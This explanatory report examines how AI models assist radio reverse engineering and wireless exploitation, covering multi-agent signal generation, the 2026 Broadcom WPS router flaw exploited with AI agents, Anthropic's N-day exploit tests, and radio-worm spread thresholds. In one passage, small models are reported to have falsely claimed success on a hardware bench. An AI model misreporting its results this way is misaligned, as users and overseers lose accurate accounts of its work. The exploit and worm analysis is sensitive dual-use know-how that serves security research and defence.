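Lei and colleagues built a system called RadioMaster to do what Qwen3.7-Max had failed to do alone. After a user describes the signal they want, the system first searches a library of wireless standards, hardware manuals and software guides for the relevant rules. One AI agent plans the work, a second carries out the plan using tools, a third builds the message and converts it to I/Q samples, and a fourth writes the script that operates the radio. Before the radio transmits anything, a simulator passes the samples through a virtual transmitter, channel and receiver. If the virtual receiver finds too many errors, the planner gets a diagnosis and tries again, up to five times.

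To pass the tests, the script had to run, the radio had to accept its settings, and a commercial receiver had to decode the transmission.

| System | Script ran | Radio accepted it | Receiver decoded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max alone, standard tasks | 24% | 24% | 1% |
| RadioMaster, standard tasks | 88% | 85% | 79% |
| RadioMaster, vague requests or tight hardware limits | 79% | 77% | 67% |

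Lei and colleagues attribute the failures of a model working alone to risks that compound across three stages. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. This calculation assumes that the stages are equally reliable, but the failures in the table are far from evenly spread. Only about one in 24 of the signals that Qwen3.7-Max got onto a radio was decodable. A script that runs without errors gives almost no indication of whether the waveform is right, so the model had no feedback it could use to correct its mistakes. When Lei and colleagues removed the simulator from RadioMaster, the share of decodable signals on standard tasks fell from 79% to 36%, while the share of scripts that ran fell only from 88% to 80%.

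The coding agents Claude Code and Codex also did badly, with at most 2% of their signals decodable, even though they could run and repair their programs in professional radio software. Lei and colleagues ran both agents on Qwen3.7-Max to keep the comparison fair, so the results don't show how well either product performs with its own maker's models.

Some of the failures were mundane, with models misreading a standard's formatting rules, requesting power settings that the radio couldn't interpret, or calling software functions that don't exist. *Making libraries practically useable in the AI-coding age* reports a similar problem with DigitalRF, a software library for radio recordings. Leading models were very bad at using it, even with web search, and documentation written for people didn't reliably help. Documentation written for language models could fix the problem. RadioMaster's library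 of manuals serves much the same purpose, and removing it cut the share of decodable signals from 79% to 45%. Models' trouble with obscure radio software may therefore be fairly temporary, since one person can write the missing documentation for everybody.

Access to real hardware seems to help even more directly. Shah and colleagues had six models from Anthropic and OpenAI build radio links on a bench, using each vendor's own coding agent. The models completed 13 of 24 runs (54%) with the hardware attached but no special tools, and 79% when they also had expert notes, instrument readings, and automatic checks that identified which device was at fault. In the hardest task, a commercial receiver had to accept packets from a tag that sends data only by reflecting another radio's signal. One of the six models managed this without the extra help, and five did with it. Each model tried each task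 only once per condition, so the percentages are imprecise.

The bench is a more elaborate version of the loop in which Claude Code pressed the Lutron remote's buttons and recorded the result. On the bench, the two smallest models, working without the extra tools, claimed success seven times when independent checks of the hardware didn't support it. A beginner who couldn't perform such a check might believe them. Users may not even need to own a radio. *RemoteRF* (2026) describes a platform of shared radios on which AI agents ran an over-the-air experiment from start to finish, within safety limits set by the server.

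Lei and colleagues also compared RadioMaster with people, which few studies do. Two engineers with radio experience worked unaided on a sample of the tasks, and three others used Codex. RadioMaster was up to 28 times faster than the first group and up to 7 times faster than the second. This suggests Codex sped up the engineers considerably, but there were only five of them, and Lei and colleagues don't mention assigning them at random, so differences in skill could explain much of the gap between the groups.

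None of these systems had to work out an unknown protocol. Lei and colleagues used Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, whose rules are public, and Shah and colleagues specified the frequency, modulation, bit rate and message in their prompts. An attacker who wanted to send an ordinary Bluetooth message would probably use a Bluetooth chip. The results are more relevant to someone who has already worked out a private protocol and needs a radio that can send messages in it.

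### Ranking targets in a Wi-Fi assessment

*WiFiPenTester* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2026) describes a system that helps authorised testers assess the security of Wi-Fi networks. Conventional software scans the area and produces a table of each network's security type, signal strength, number of connected devices and recent activity. The model, OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-4o-mini, reads this table rather than the radio signals, ranks the networks by how feasible an assessment looks, explains its ranking and recommends a strategy. It drafts the report at the end.

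The human tester must approve each request to the model, after seeing its cost, and each step that could disrupt a network. The tester also chooses the target and can ignore the ranking. Conventional tools do all the transmitting, and the model cannot trigger them. Al-Sinani and Mitchell consider this separation essential because a mistake on a shared radio band can affect bystanders.

They report that the model improved the choice of targets and that its choices often matched expert judgement, but they give no accuracy figure or comparison with testers working without it, and leave such benchmarking to future work. They noticed that small changes in the wording or order of the data could alter the ranking, and that networks which looked promising in the scan sometimes weren't a few minutes later. The model tended to rank networks higher if they had a strong signal, active devices and weak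 security. A spreadsheet could sort networks by those three properties, so it isn't clear how much the model added.

### Which steps researchers have measured

The evidence covers the two ends of the reverse-engineering chain much better than the middle.

| Step | Best measured result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and measuring a signal | 95.8%, by GPT-5.5 writing code | Synthetic signals, with a rough scan supplied |
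| Identifying the modulation | 82.4% by family and 47.8% by exact type, by RF-GPT | Synthetic signals and a specially trained model |
| Recovering bits from an unfamiliar signal | None | |
| Dividing messages into fields | F1 of 0.76, by o3 in an expert-built system | Ordinary networks, and it needs the receiving program |
| Working out a radio device's authentication | None | |
| Sending a valid message | 79% decodable, by RadioMaster | Public standards only |

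It is surprising that bit recovery hasn't been measured, since analysts find this step so frustrating. Shah and colleagues' models decoded on-off-keyed packets, but with the bit rate and the correct message known beforehand. The Lutron hobbyist's model started with a modulation that other people had already identified. Zhang and colleagues may come closest to measuring it. Their hardest problems required, among other things, a quantity that a purpose-built blind decoder (a program that isn't told the signal's settings) could recover in 34 of 40 cases. No model ever fully met that requirement, but those problems also involved crowded spectrum, and an early error could make a model lose the later points.

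For a simple remote, this gap probably doesn't matter much, because a model that can write code should be able to run or imitate the free programs that already decode its signals. A model's performance on an unusual encoding or scrambled data is much harder to predict. Researchers could test this easily by generating recordings of invented protocols and comparing the bits the model recovers with the original ones.

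## The Broadcom Wi-Fi flaw of 2026: what a working radio exploit requires

A model that recovers a signal's bits can help someone communicate with a device, but an over-the-air exploit lets them take over the device. On 16 October 2026, Quentin Kaiser, a Belgian security researcher, presented such an exploit at Hexacon, a conference in Paris. It lets someone within Wi-Fi range run code on certain home routers without the network's password. Kaiser used AI agents for the research and says AI reduced months of work to less than a week.

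The flaw is in the chipmaker Broadcom's software for Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), which lets users join a network by pressing a button instead of typing a password. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026) reports that the software mishandles some setup messages, which corrupts the router's memory. An attacker can send these messages without logging in, so changing or strengthening the password doesn't help.

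### A flaw that Broadcom knew about

Kaiser traced the faulty code back to at least 2010. By his account, Broadcom learned of the flaw in 2018, shipped an incomplete fix, and then told its customers to switch to a different Wi-Fi program. Many routers still have the old code. Mynavi News' *BroadcomのWi-Fiソフトに重大な脆弱性、CiscoやTP-Linkなどのルーターに影響* (2026) reports that Kaiser notified Broadcom on 18 July 2026. Ten days later the company replied that a patch was available and that he should contact the manufacturers. The devices he had tested were still unpatched on 15 October, and he published his findings the next day, when the usual 90-day disclosure period had run out.

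The flaw has no CVE, the public identifier that companies use to track security flaws. Broadcom declined to request one because it considered the software obsolete. Kaiser then went to the CERT Coordination Center, an organisation that helps researchers and manufacturers handle reports of security flaws, but it closed the case the same day because Broadcom assigns the CVEs for its own products. TechRadar's *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk* points out that Broadcom has issued no public advisory, so its position is known only from Kaiser's account of their correspondence.

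Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *16-year-old Broadcom Wi-Fi flaw exposes millions of routers* (2026) that without an identifier for the flaw, scanning products have nothing to look for and no purchasing rule pushes an internet provider to act. Kaiser believes Broadcom's silence is why so many manufacturers never patched.

He found the flaw exploitable on gateways (combined modems and routers) from three of Belgium's four large internet providers, Proximus, Orange Belgium and VOO. On an Orange gateway, his exploit read the Wi-Fi password from the device's storage and sent it back over the air, and he used the password to join the network. On a Proximus gateway, he opened a remote command line. He says the attack works from across the street but hasn't published a distance. He reported no real-world attacks, and in late October Orange and the Spanish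 operator Telefónica told Xataka that they knew of none either (*Movistar y Orange aclaran qué debes hacer si tienes un router afectado*).

Kaiser estimates that the flaw affects millions of devices worldwide. According to Cybernews' *Secret Broadcom chip flaw lets nearby hackers take over millions of routers*, his figures for Belgium are 850,000 gateways from Proximus, 500,000 from VOO and 210,000 from Orange, or about 1.56 million in total. He calls these numbers "napkin maths". His longer list of affected products includes both confirmed and unconfirmed cases. Some of the unconfirmed ones are based on an automated check that can also flag patched devices.

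A router with a Broadcom chip isn't necessarily vulnerable. Kaiser listened passively to Wi-Fi networks around Paris, and Clubic's *Faille Wi-Fi critique* reports that he classed one older Orange model and one SFR model as unpatched, while newer boxes from Orange and Bouygues Telecom had the fix. A single model can also exist in several variants, so these results may not apply to every customer's router.

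### How much the AI contributed

Kaiser's post about the flaw is called *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers*. Clubic quotes him as writing that the work took less than a week with leading AI models, and reports that the agents cost €103. Mynavi News adds that he estimated it would have taken him months alone. Neither outlet names the model or explains how he and the agents divided the work. Xataka describes it as a model specialised in cybersecurity, which would make the result somewhat less informative about ordinary chatbots.

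Kaiser had a lot of experience with this kind of firmware before he gave any of it to an AI agent, so he could probably tell quickly when an agent was wrong. Kaiser (2021), in *VOOdoo*, described taking over VOO's cable modems, which used Broadcom chips and the same small operating system, eCos, as some of the gateways in the new research. Data News' *Un chercheur en sécurité aide VOO à résoudre une vulnérabilité* put the number of modems he could in theory have controlled at 180,000. The modems were Netgear CG3700Bs, and IlSoftware.it's *Milioni di router Broadcom vulnerabili via Wi-Fi* also lists the CG3700 among the devices in the 2026 research.

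His estimate of months, like the air purifier owner's, is a guess about work he didn't do. It is also unclear what the week included. Three months passed between his report to Broadcom and the conference, which was plenty of time to improve the demonstrations.

Finding the flaw didn't require AI, since Broadcom knew about it in 2018, before language models could do this kind of work. Broadcom also told Kaiser that it had heard about the flaw from others. The case is therefore good evidence that an expert with AI can produce a working radio exploit quickly and cheaply, but almost no evidence about what a beginner could do.

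### The effort behind earlier radio exploits

Such work used to take experts a long time. Quarkslab's *reverse engineering broadcom wireless chipsets* (2019) describes a six-month internship in which a researcher obtained Broadcom's Wi-Fi firmware, analysed it, ran parts of it on an ordinary computer and tested it for flaws, finding five.

Beniamini (2017), of Google's security research team Project Zero, describes an attack on Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips for phones in two parts. He explains that phone makers had spent years strengthening the software on the main processor, and that attackers tend to look for an easier way in, such as the Wi-Fi chip. Controlling the chip didn't give him control of the phone, so in the second part he had to find a route from the chip to the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system.

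Broadpwn, published the same year, attacked Broadcom Wi-Fi chips in iPhones and Android phones. Nitay Artenstein's *BROADPWN* describes two defences that had made remote attacks on modern systems very difficult. One prevents the processor from running data as if it were code. The other shuffles the positions of programs in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where anything is. An attacker who is already running a program on the device may be able to find out where things are, but a remote attacker has far fewer ways to interact with the device. According to the paper, these defences had stopped hundreds of remote flaws from being turned into working attacks, but researchers who attack embedded systems such as routers don't have this problem.

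The best-known example of the effort involved is an exploit that Ian Beer, also of Project Zero, published in 2020. It took over nearby iPhones through Apple's direct wireless link, which AirDrop uses, and the owner didn't have to touch the phone. Beer worked on it alone for about six months, and Apple fixed the flaw before he published.

AI can't be credited with the whole difference between Beer's six months and Kaiser's week, because Beer attacked a well-defended phone and Kaiser attacked old routers. Kaiser's exploit also ran with full privileges on the router as soon as it worked, so he didn't need a second stage like Beniamini's. Kaiser's own estimate of months is probably a fairer baseline than Beer's six months, though nobody can check it.

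### Why a flaw is not yet an exploit

An attacker may have to work out how to get the firmware for each device model separately. In 2021 Kaiser used a free program that copies firmware from Broadcom-based modems, but the program needs a description of each model's memory layout. Nobody had written one for his modem, so he had to collect the information from the device itself.

After finding a flaw and sending a message that triggers it, the attacker needs to know what happened inside the device. From outside, a crashed router may look the same as one that ignored the message, and some devices restart the failed program too quickly for anyone to notice. Even an obvious crash reveals little about its cause. Black Duck's *CyRC Discovers Critical WLAN Vulnerabilities in ASUS and TP-Link Routers (CVE-2025-14631)* describes a different flaw in Broadcom's software, which testers noticed because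 the router's 5 GHz network stopped working until someone restarted the router by hand. The outage showed that the router had a problem, and the testers supplied detailed debug logs about two weeks after their first report.

A researcher can get around this by buying the same router, opening it and connecting to a hardware interface that reports crashes as they happen. An attacker can't see these reports from the victim's router, so they have to get the exploit working on their own router and hope that the target behaves identically.

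The radio link adds difficulties. Wi-Fi messages have a maximum size, so an attacker can't send a large program in one message. Messages also get lost or arrive late. If an attack needs 100 messages and each has a 99% chance of arriving, all 100 will arrive only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Wi-Fi automatically resends many lost messages, which helps a lot, but a resent message arrives later, and the router's state may have changed in the meantime. As a result, an exploit that works every time with the antennas side by side may fail from the next building.

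The last obstacle is that memory layouts differ between models and firmware versions. Many old routers don't randomize their memory layout, so two routers of the same model with the same firmware should have much the same one. But when a manufacturer compiles the software for another model or releases an update, parts of the program move. An exploit written for one layout will usually just crash a device with a different one, so the attacker has to find out which model and version the victim owns and adapt the exploit to it.

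Most of these obstacles combine a reasoning problem with a physical one.

| Obstacle | What reasoning can solve | What needs hardware or repeated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the firmware | Unpacking or decrypting an image that the manufacturer offers for download | Copying it from a device when there is no download |
| Finding the flaw | Reading the decompiled code and working out which messages reach it | Confirming that a real device behaves as the code suggests |
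| Crashes that are invisible from outside | Interpreting a crash report | Opening a device to obtain the report, and restarting it after each failure |
| Lost and delayed messages | Designing an attack that tolerates them | Measuring how often it works at a realistic distance |
| Different memory layouts | Working out each layout from the firmware | Getting each version of the firmware and testing the result |

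Language models should help most with the work in the middle column, which includes most of what used to require rare expertise. That may be why Kaiser gained so much from them. He already had the skills for the right-hand column, and he needed only a handful of Belgian gateways, which are not hard to find in that country.

### Anthropic's measurements of N-day exploits

An N-day is a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on some devices. The patch helps attackers, because they can compare the software before and after the update to see what changed, and work backwards to the flaw. This used to take long enough that most users could install the update before an attack came. For example, the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

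*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's models could automate this work. The tests used 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and 21 for the Windows kernel. The models saw the source code changes for Firefox, but for Windows they had only the compiled programs, decompiler output, and Microsoft's brief public notices. They had to trigger each flaw and crash the program, then turn the crash into an exploit.

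| | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes by Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Crashes by Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Working exploits by Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

Anthropic had released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The model wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of them.

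Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the Windows flaws, close to Mythos Preview's total, but never gained control of the system. It built several of the pieces needed for an exploit but couldn't combine them. Someone who used a similar model to crash a router might therefore still be far from running code on it.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. This is probably right about the work they measured, but specialists had built the test system, chosen the flaws and written the software that checked the results. A beginner would have to reproduce some of that or find it ready-made. Xiao and colleagues also note that a real attack involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. They tested none of these steps, and delivery is much of the difficulty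 with a radio exploit.

### Whether the results carry over to routers

There are good reasons to think that the Windows results partly apply to routers. They show that models can work without source code, which is rarely available for router firmware. Many old routers also lack the defences that made the Windows exploits difficult. Kaiser's €103 is far below $2,000, and although an expert was guiding the agents, some of the difference may be due to a weaker target.

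Researchers at the security company Forescout built a system around Claude models to search for flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks used in embedded devices. These stacks are the software that lets devices communicate over networks. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that the researchers confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. The search took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project that covered 14 stacks. Using the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300.

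Those figures exclude the time the researchers spent building the system, including writing 32 search rules based on their years of earlier work. The system also missed 49 of the 82 known flaws used for comparison, and 213 of the 312 distinct suspected flaws it flagged were not confirmed. Inspecting compiled software cost about six times as much as inspecting source code. Most importantly, the system stopped after triggering a flaw, which corresponds to the crashes in Anthropic's tests, not the exploits.

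Routers differ most from Anthropic's setup in the feedback a model gets. In the Windows work, the models used a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that the researchers had configured to crash immediately when a memory error occurred. Scripts reported to the model whether and how the machine had crashed. Testing a router requires the physical device, unless someone can imitate its hardware well enough to run the firmware on a computer.

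Suppose a router takes two minutes to restart and the exploit takes 200 failed attempts to get right. Restarts alone would take nearly seven hours on one router, while twenty virtual copies could make the same number of attempts in 20 minutes. Seven hours is a nuisance, but it wouldn't stop anyone willing to spend a week. An agent could switch the router off and on through a relay, much as Claude Code pressed the buttons of the Lutron remote. Someone would have to build this setup and connect it to the router's debug port, which takes some skill in electronics.

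The Windows exploits also started from an easier position, because each one ran on the target machine as an ordinary user and gained full control from there. An attacker with a radio has no program on the router and learns about the router only from the messages it sends. None of Anthropic's tests included this difficulty.

An attacker could probably reach many routers without adapting an exploit to every model. Covering every product that contains Broadcom's code would require many firmware versions and a lot of testing, because dozens of manufacturers use it. But internet providers give the same few gateways to huge numbers of customers and usually update them centrally, so one layout may be correct for a large share of a provider's network. Adapting an exploit should also take less work than writing the first one, because the flaw is the same and only its surroundings differ. Kaiser's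 exploits covered routers with two different operating systems, eCos and Linux. Nobody appears to have measured how well a model can make such adaptations without an expert, although a test with a dozen old routers would be fairly cheap.

If an exploit cost $2,000 and worked on all 210,000 of the gateways that Kaiser attributes to Orange Belgium, developing it would cost about one cent per device. Getting within range of each device would cost far more, but that expense doesn't matter to an attacker who wants one particular network. Kaiser thinks the flaw would suit attackers who first break into a computer near their target and then use its Wi-Fi to reach the target's network. The Hacker News notes that Russian state hackers have used this method. It requires no travel, provided the attackers can find a suitable computer close to the target.

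### Flaws that nobody will patch

Kaiser calls the flaw a "forever day" on the older eCos-based chips because he found no working fix for them and expects none. The newer Linux-based devices can be fixed, but only if each manufacturer does the work, sometimes for products it stopped supporting years ago.

Even a supported product can wait months for a fix after the chipmaker has supplied one. Black Duck reported the Broadcom flaw in December 2024, and its testers had a working fix from Broadcom 39 days later. ASUS took another six months to confirm that updates were available for all its affected routers.

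Patches often never reach vulnerable devices. Tom's Hardware's *A wireless device exploit uncovered 11 years ago still hasn't been fixed* covers a study by the security company NetRise of Pixie Dust, a different WPS weakness, which researchers disclosed in 2014. NetRise found 24 devices whose manufacturers had released vulnerable firmware, on average 7.7 years after the disclosure. Only four of these devices received a patch. Thirteen were still officially supported but unpatched, and seven had reached the end of their support without a fix.

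Broadcom's code has a similar history. ONEKEY, a firmware security company, found signs that Broadcom had fixed another group of flaws as early as 2011, yet devices that Cisco, Linksys and others released years later still had them. One of the flaws will never be patched in a line of Cisco routers. In these cases, device makers kept building products from old copies of the code after the chipmaker had fixed it.

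Abandoned products are easy targets for practised researchers. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* (2025) describes how a team from that security firm, working from the local network, took over a discontinued Netgear router and a discontinued home network security box from the antivirus company Bitdefender for a competition. Some of the software in Forescout's study no longer has a vendor to report flaws to.

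An internet provider can sometimes protect a device that its manufacturer won't fix. In 2021 Netgear considered VOO's modem too old to fix, so VOO changed the modem's configuration. Within weeks of Kaiser's disclosure, Xataka reported that Orange had started sending updates to its affected routers and that Telefónica was testing its own. *Уязвимость Broadcom WPS* (2026), on the minor Russian site electrikman.ru, reports that Proximus switched off WPS on all its gateways, which would be a quick response if true. Kaiser's publicity seems to have achieved more in a few weeks than Broadcom's private notices had in eight years, at least for devices that providers can update remotely.

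For Windows, the most important of Anthropic's findings is speed, because Microsoft needs about a week to patch most computers in a managed fleet, and a model can now finish an exploit before then. Speed matters less for a forever day, such as a flaw in a router that will never get a patch, because an attacker could always have taken six months to write the exploit. A model that writes it in a day mainly reduces the cost and expertise required, which matters if few people with that expertise wanted to attack old routers. The routers also stay unpatched while models improve, so a beginner who can't write an exploit with a 2026 model may be able to with a 2027 model.

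## Worms that spread by radio: smart lamps, routers and robots

Kaiser's router exploit reaches only devices near the attacker. A worm wouldn't have that limit, because every infected router would attack the routers near it. But it would need a flaw that can be exploited without any action by the owner, a device whose radio can transmit the attack, and enough vulnerable devices within range of each other.

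To spread by radio, a worm needs infected devices that can transmit, and many gadgets can't. An attacker who took over one of Lutron's older dimmers, for example, might be unable to send anything from it, because the protocol is one-way. Smart lamps, Wi-Fi routers and Bluetooth robots both send and receive, and researchers have studied possible worms for all three.

### The lamps that flashed SOS

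The best-known case involves the Philips Hue, a lamp that people control from a phone. Hue lamps communicate over Zigbee, a low-power radio standard for household devices. In November 2016, *IoT Goes Nuclear* (Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues) described a worm that would spread from lamp to lamp using only the lamps' own radios.

They faced two obstacles. An installed lamp belongs to its owner's network and should ignore devices outside it. Zigbee lets a new controller claim a lamp, but a proximity test is supposed to ensure that the controller is very close by. The researchers found a bug in the test that let them claim lamps from far away.

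The other obstacle was that a lamp installs new firmware only if the update is correctly encrypted and authenticated. Philips used one global key for this. The researchers recovered the key without seeing a genuine update. They used a side-channel attack, which infers a secret from physical traces of a chip's work, such as its power consumption, without breaking the cipher.

The equipment was readily available and cost a few hundred dollars, but the expertise was rare. The New York Times' *Why Light Bulbs May Be the Next Hacker Target* describes one team member, Adi Shamir, as a cryptographer who helped pioneer modern encryption. A language model might now explain much of the method to a less experienced person. Someone would still have to take careful measurements from a real chip, but if the devices share a key, only one person has to do this.

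The researchers tested the takeover from a car and from a drone. While driving past their faculty at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, they made lamps flicker from more than 70 metres away. For the drone test, they installed several lamps on one floor of an office building in Beersheba and launched the drone 350 metres away. The lamps flickered irregularly at first and more steadily as the drone approached. When it hovered outside, the lamps disconnected from their controller and flashed SOS in Morse code. The researchers also loaded altered firmware onto a lamp, and the official Hue app displayed the version name they had made up.

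In both tests the attack came from a purpose-built kit, not an infected lamp. Roberts (2016), in *Light Bulbs Flash “SOS” in Scary Internet of Things Attack*, writes that the drone infected the lamps with a virus, which is more than the researchers claim for that test. Ronen and colleagues do write that they "developed and verified" an infection that spreads between lamps. Philips disagreed, saying in a press release reprinted in Donoff (2016), *Philips Issues Response to Nov. 3rd New York Times Article*, that nobody created a virus and that the academics "merely demonstrated the possibility of an attack". The demonstrations clearly established the two hardest steps, taking over a lamp at a distance and replacing its firmware, but the researchers only calculated the spread across a city.

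Philips learned of the problem in the summer and asked the researchers to wait until it had a fix, which it released on 4 October. It rated the security impact as low because an attacker would have to be near the lamps and have specialist hardware and unpublished software. That assessment is reasonable for attacks on one lamp at a time, but a worm's author would need to be nearby with the hardware only for the first lamp.

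Zigbee Alliance's *The Alliance Statement on Security* blames a bug in one chip supplier's software and says the standard itself needed no change. The fix appears to have been partial. According to one of the researchers, it stopped people from taking over lamps at a distance but not from creating malicious updates (asmag, 2016). Consistent with that, the security company Check Point later found that a nearby attacker could still control Hue lamps through a malicious update, and from there reach the hub that connects them to the home network (MacRumors, 2020).

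### How many devices a worm needs

The reproduction number is the average number of further devices that each infected device infects. Suppose devices are scattered at random with n vulnerable ones per unit area, each with radio range r. An average device then has nπr² vulnerable neighbours. If an attack on a neighbour succeeds with probability p, the reproduction number at the start is

R = p × n × πr².

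If R stays at 2, one infection leads to 2 more, then 4, then 8, and the tenth round adds 1,024. If R is 0.5, the worm infects an average of two devices, including the first, before it dies out.

This arithmetic assumes that each infected device finds new victims. That is nearly true early on for an internet worm that picks addresses at random, but not for a radio worm, because nearby devices can reach many of the same victims. When a device infects a random neighbour, about 59% of the area within the neighbour's range is already within the first device's range. A radio worm can therefore start with R well above 1 and still die out after a few streets.

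Percolation theory gives the density of devices at which a worm stops dying out. If a disc of radius r/2 is drawn around each device, two discs overlap exactly when their devices are within range r, so a chain of overlapping discs is a path that a worm could follow. *Critical polynomials in the nonplanar and continuum percolation models* (2020) treats overlapping discs as linked in the same way. The density is measured by the filling factor, which is the total area of all the discs, counting overlaps more than once, divided by the area of the region. *Topological data analysis of continuum percolation with disks* (2018) gives a numerical estimate of about 1.128 for the critical value, whose exact figure is unknown. Above this value, one giant cluster contains a substantial share of all the devices, while below it even the largest cluster contains only a tiny part.

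Setting n × π(r/2)² equal to 1.128 gives the percolation threshold:

n = 4.51 ÷ (πr²).

The average device therefore needs about 4.5 vulnerable neighbours if every attack succeeds. The table gives the result for several ranges and for the whole of Paris, which covers about 105 square kilometres.

| Radio range | Vulnerable devices needed per km² | Needed in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres | 6,400 | 670,000 |
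| 30 metres | 1,600 | 168,000 |
| 50 metres | 575 | 60,000 |
| 100 metres | 144 | 15,000 |

The last row matches Ronen and colleagues' estimate that a lamp worm would die out in Paris if the city had fewer than about 15,000 smart lamps, and would spread everywhere if it had more. They thought Paris almost certainly had more than that already.

Wi-Fi routers are much more common than smart lamps. If a district has 5,000 routers per square kilometre, each with a range of 50 metres, a worm can spread through it once 575 per square kilometre, or 11.5%, are vulnerable. If attackers can exploit a flaw without the network's password, as with the one in Broadcom's software, every unpatched router with that flaw would count towards the 11.5%.

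Ronen and colleagues also write that the infection would spread everywhere within minutes, which seems too fast. A round city of 105 square kilometres has a radius of 5.8 kilometres, so a worm that starts in the centre needs at least 58 hops of 100 metres to reach the edge. Near the threshold it needs many more, because the path winds around gaps. At five minutes a hop, 58 hops would take nearly five hours, which is still much faster than most owners install updates.

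### Walls, gaps, movement and patches

The threshold depends on the square of the range, so small changes in range matter a lot. Walls that cut a lamp's range from 100 metres to 30 would raise the number needed in Paris from 15,000 to 168,000, and it is much less clear that Paris had that many in 2016. The 70 metres that the researchers achieved from a car could overstate a lamp's range, since their kit may have had a better antenna than a lamp inside a ceiling fitting.

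Real devices also cluster in apartment blocks and offices instead of being scattered at random, so a worm could spread there even if the city's average density were far below the threshold. A park, a railway or a wide river can stop it from reaching the next cluster. The formula also treats the city as flat, although in a tall building some of a router's closest neighbours are on the floors above and below.

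An infected phone or car can carry a worm across a gap to a new cluster of devices. If devices move around enough, each infected one keeps coming within range of new targets, and the simpler condition that R must exceed 1 applies.

Patching reduces the density of vulnerable devices. If the density starts at n and the threshold is n_c, owners or manufacturers have to patch a share of 1 − n_c/n to stop the worm from crossing the area. For a threshold of 575 vulnerable routers per square kilometre, that share is 42.5% if the density starts at 1,000 and 88.5% if it starts at 5,000. The patches also have to arrive before the worm does. Ronen and colleagues point out that malicious firmware could disable further updates, leaving no practical way to repair a lamp.

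A patch can also stop a worm by shortening its range. If the Hue fix restored a proximity limit of one metre, the threshold would rise by a factor of 100², or 10,000, and the worm would need about 150 million lamps in Paris to spread across the city. Philips could therefore have stopped a city-wide worm without fixing the weakness in its firmware updates, although anyone close enough to a lamp could still exploit it.

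### A simulated outbreak among Wi-Fi routers

In *WiFi networks and malware epidemiology* (2009), Hu, Myers and colleagues used the locations of real routers in seven American urban areas instead of random points. Volunteers had recorded the locations while driving around with receivers, which made the routers appear to be in the street, so the researchers moved each one a random distance to compensate. They then linked all routers within 45 metres of each other.

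Hu and colleagues' worm broke weak encryption and guessed the administrator's password, then replaced the router's firmware with its own. It exploited no flaw in the firmware. Most routers at the time used no encryption. Of those that did, Hu and colleagues assumed that 30% used WPA, which they treated as unbreakable, and that the rest used WEP, an older system that takes two to four days to break. They assumed that half of the unencrypted routers still had the manufacturer's default password, and that the worm could guess 36% of the other passwords. Infecting a router with no encryption and a default password took five minutes.

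Each simulation began with five infected routers and covered two weeks. Most infections happened in the first day or two. By the end, the worm controlled between 10% and 55% of the routers that didn't use WPA, depending on the city. IEEE Spectrum's *What a Wi-Fi Worm Outbreak Would Look Like* reports a total of 18,000 infected routers in New York.

The third column of the table below gives an estimate of how many neighbours the worm could eventually have broken into, based on each city's average and these assumptions about encryption and passwords.

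| City | Average neighbours | Neighbours open to the worm | Default-password routers infected in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23.9 | 13.6 | 88% |
| Boston | 21.3 | 12.5 | 60% |
| Chicago | 20.3 | 10.9 | 62% |
| Seattle | 11.9 | 6.8 | 67% |
| San Francisco | 9.6 | 4.9 | 20% |

By the same estimate, the worm could have broken into 58% of San Francisco's non-WPA routers, close to New York's 62%. But San Francisco's routers had only 4.9 open neighbours on average, barely above the 4.5 that the formula requires, and most of the weak ones escaped because the worm never reached them. Seattle did worse than Boston despite having far fewer neighbours per router, so the average alone doesn't determine how far the worm spreads. Hu and colleagues note that a narrow strip, a sparse patch or a few WPA routers in the right places can seal off part of a city.

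They also raised the share of encrypted routers to see when the worm would fail. Infections fell to almost nothing once 60% to 70% of routers used encryption, which by their estimate meant that 20% to 30% used WPA. An earlier version of the study, Hu, Myers and colleagues (2007), *WiFi Epidemiology*, explains that modest improvements help so much because a radio worm, unlike internet malware, has no long-range links to get around a protected neighbourhood.

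The least realistic assumption is probably that the worm could install itself on every router it entered. Routers have different processors and firmware, so malicious firmware written for one model won't normally run on another. If the worm ran on only a third of New York's routers, the average number of open neighbours would fall from 13.6 to about 4.5, right at the threshold. In San Francisco, it would have to run on 92% of routers to reach the threshold. A worm's author would have to prepare versions for many router models in advance, unless the worm could use a language model to adapt itself.

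### What better encryption changed

By 2013 the worm that Hu and colleagues simulated would probably have failed. Sanatinia, Narain and Noubir recorded more than 89,000 access points in four Boston neighbourhoods that spring for *Wireless Spreading of WiFi APs Infections using WPS Flaws*. Between 68% and 80% used WPA or its successor, WPA2, well above the share that was enough to stop the worm in the simulation.

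However, many of those routers had a new weakness in WPS, the setup feature behind Broadcom's flaw. WPS also let a device join a network with an eight-digit PIN, and a design mistake allowed an attacker to test the two halves of the PIN separately, which reduced the number of possibilities from 10 million to 11,000. WPS was switched on in 31% to 51% of the WPA routers. Of the 25 access points the researchers tried, only two locked out someone who kept guessing.

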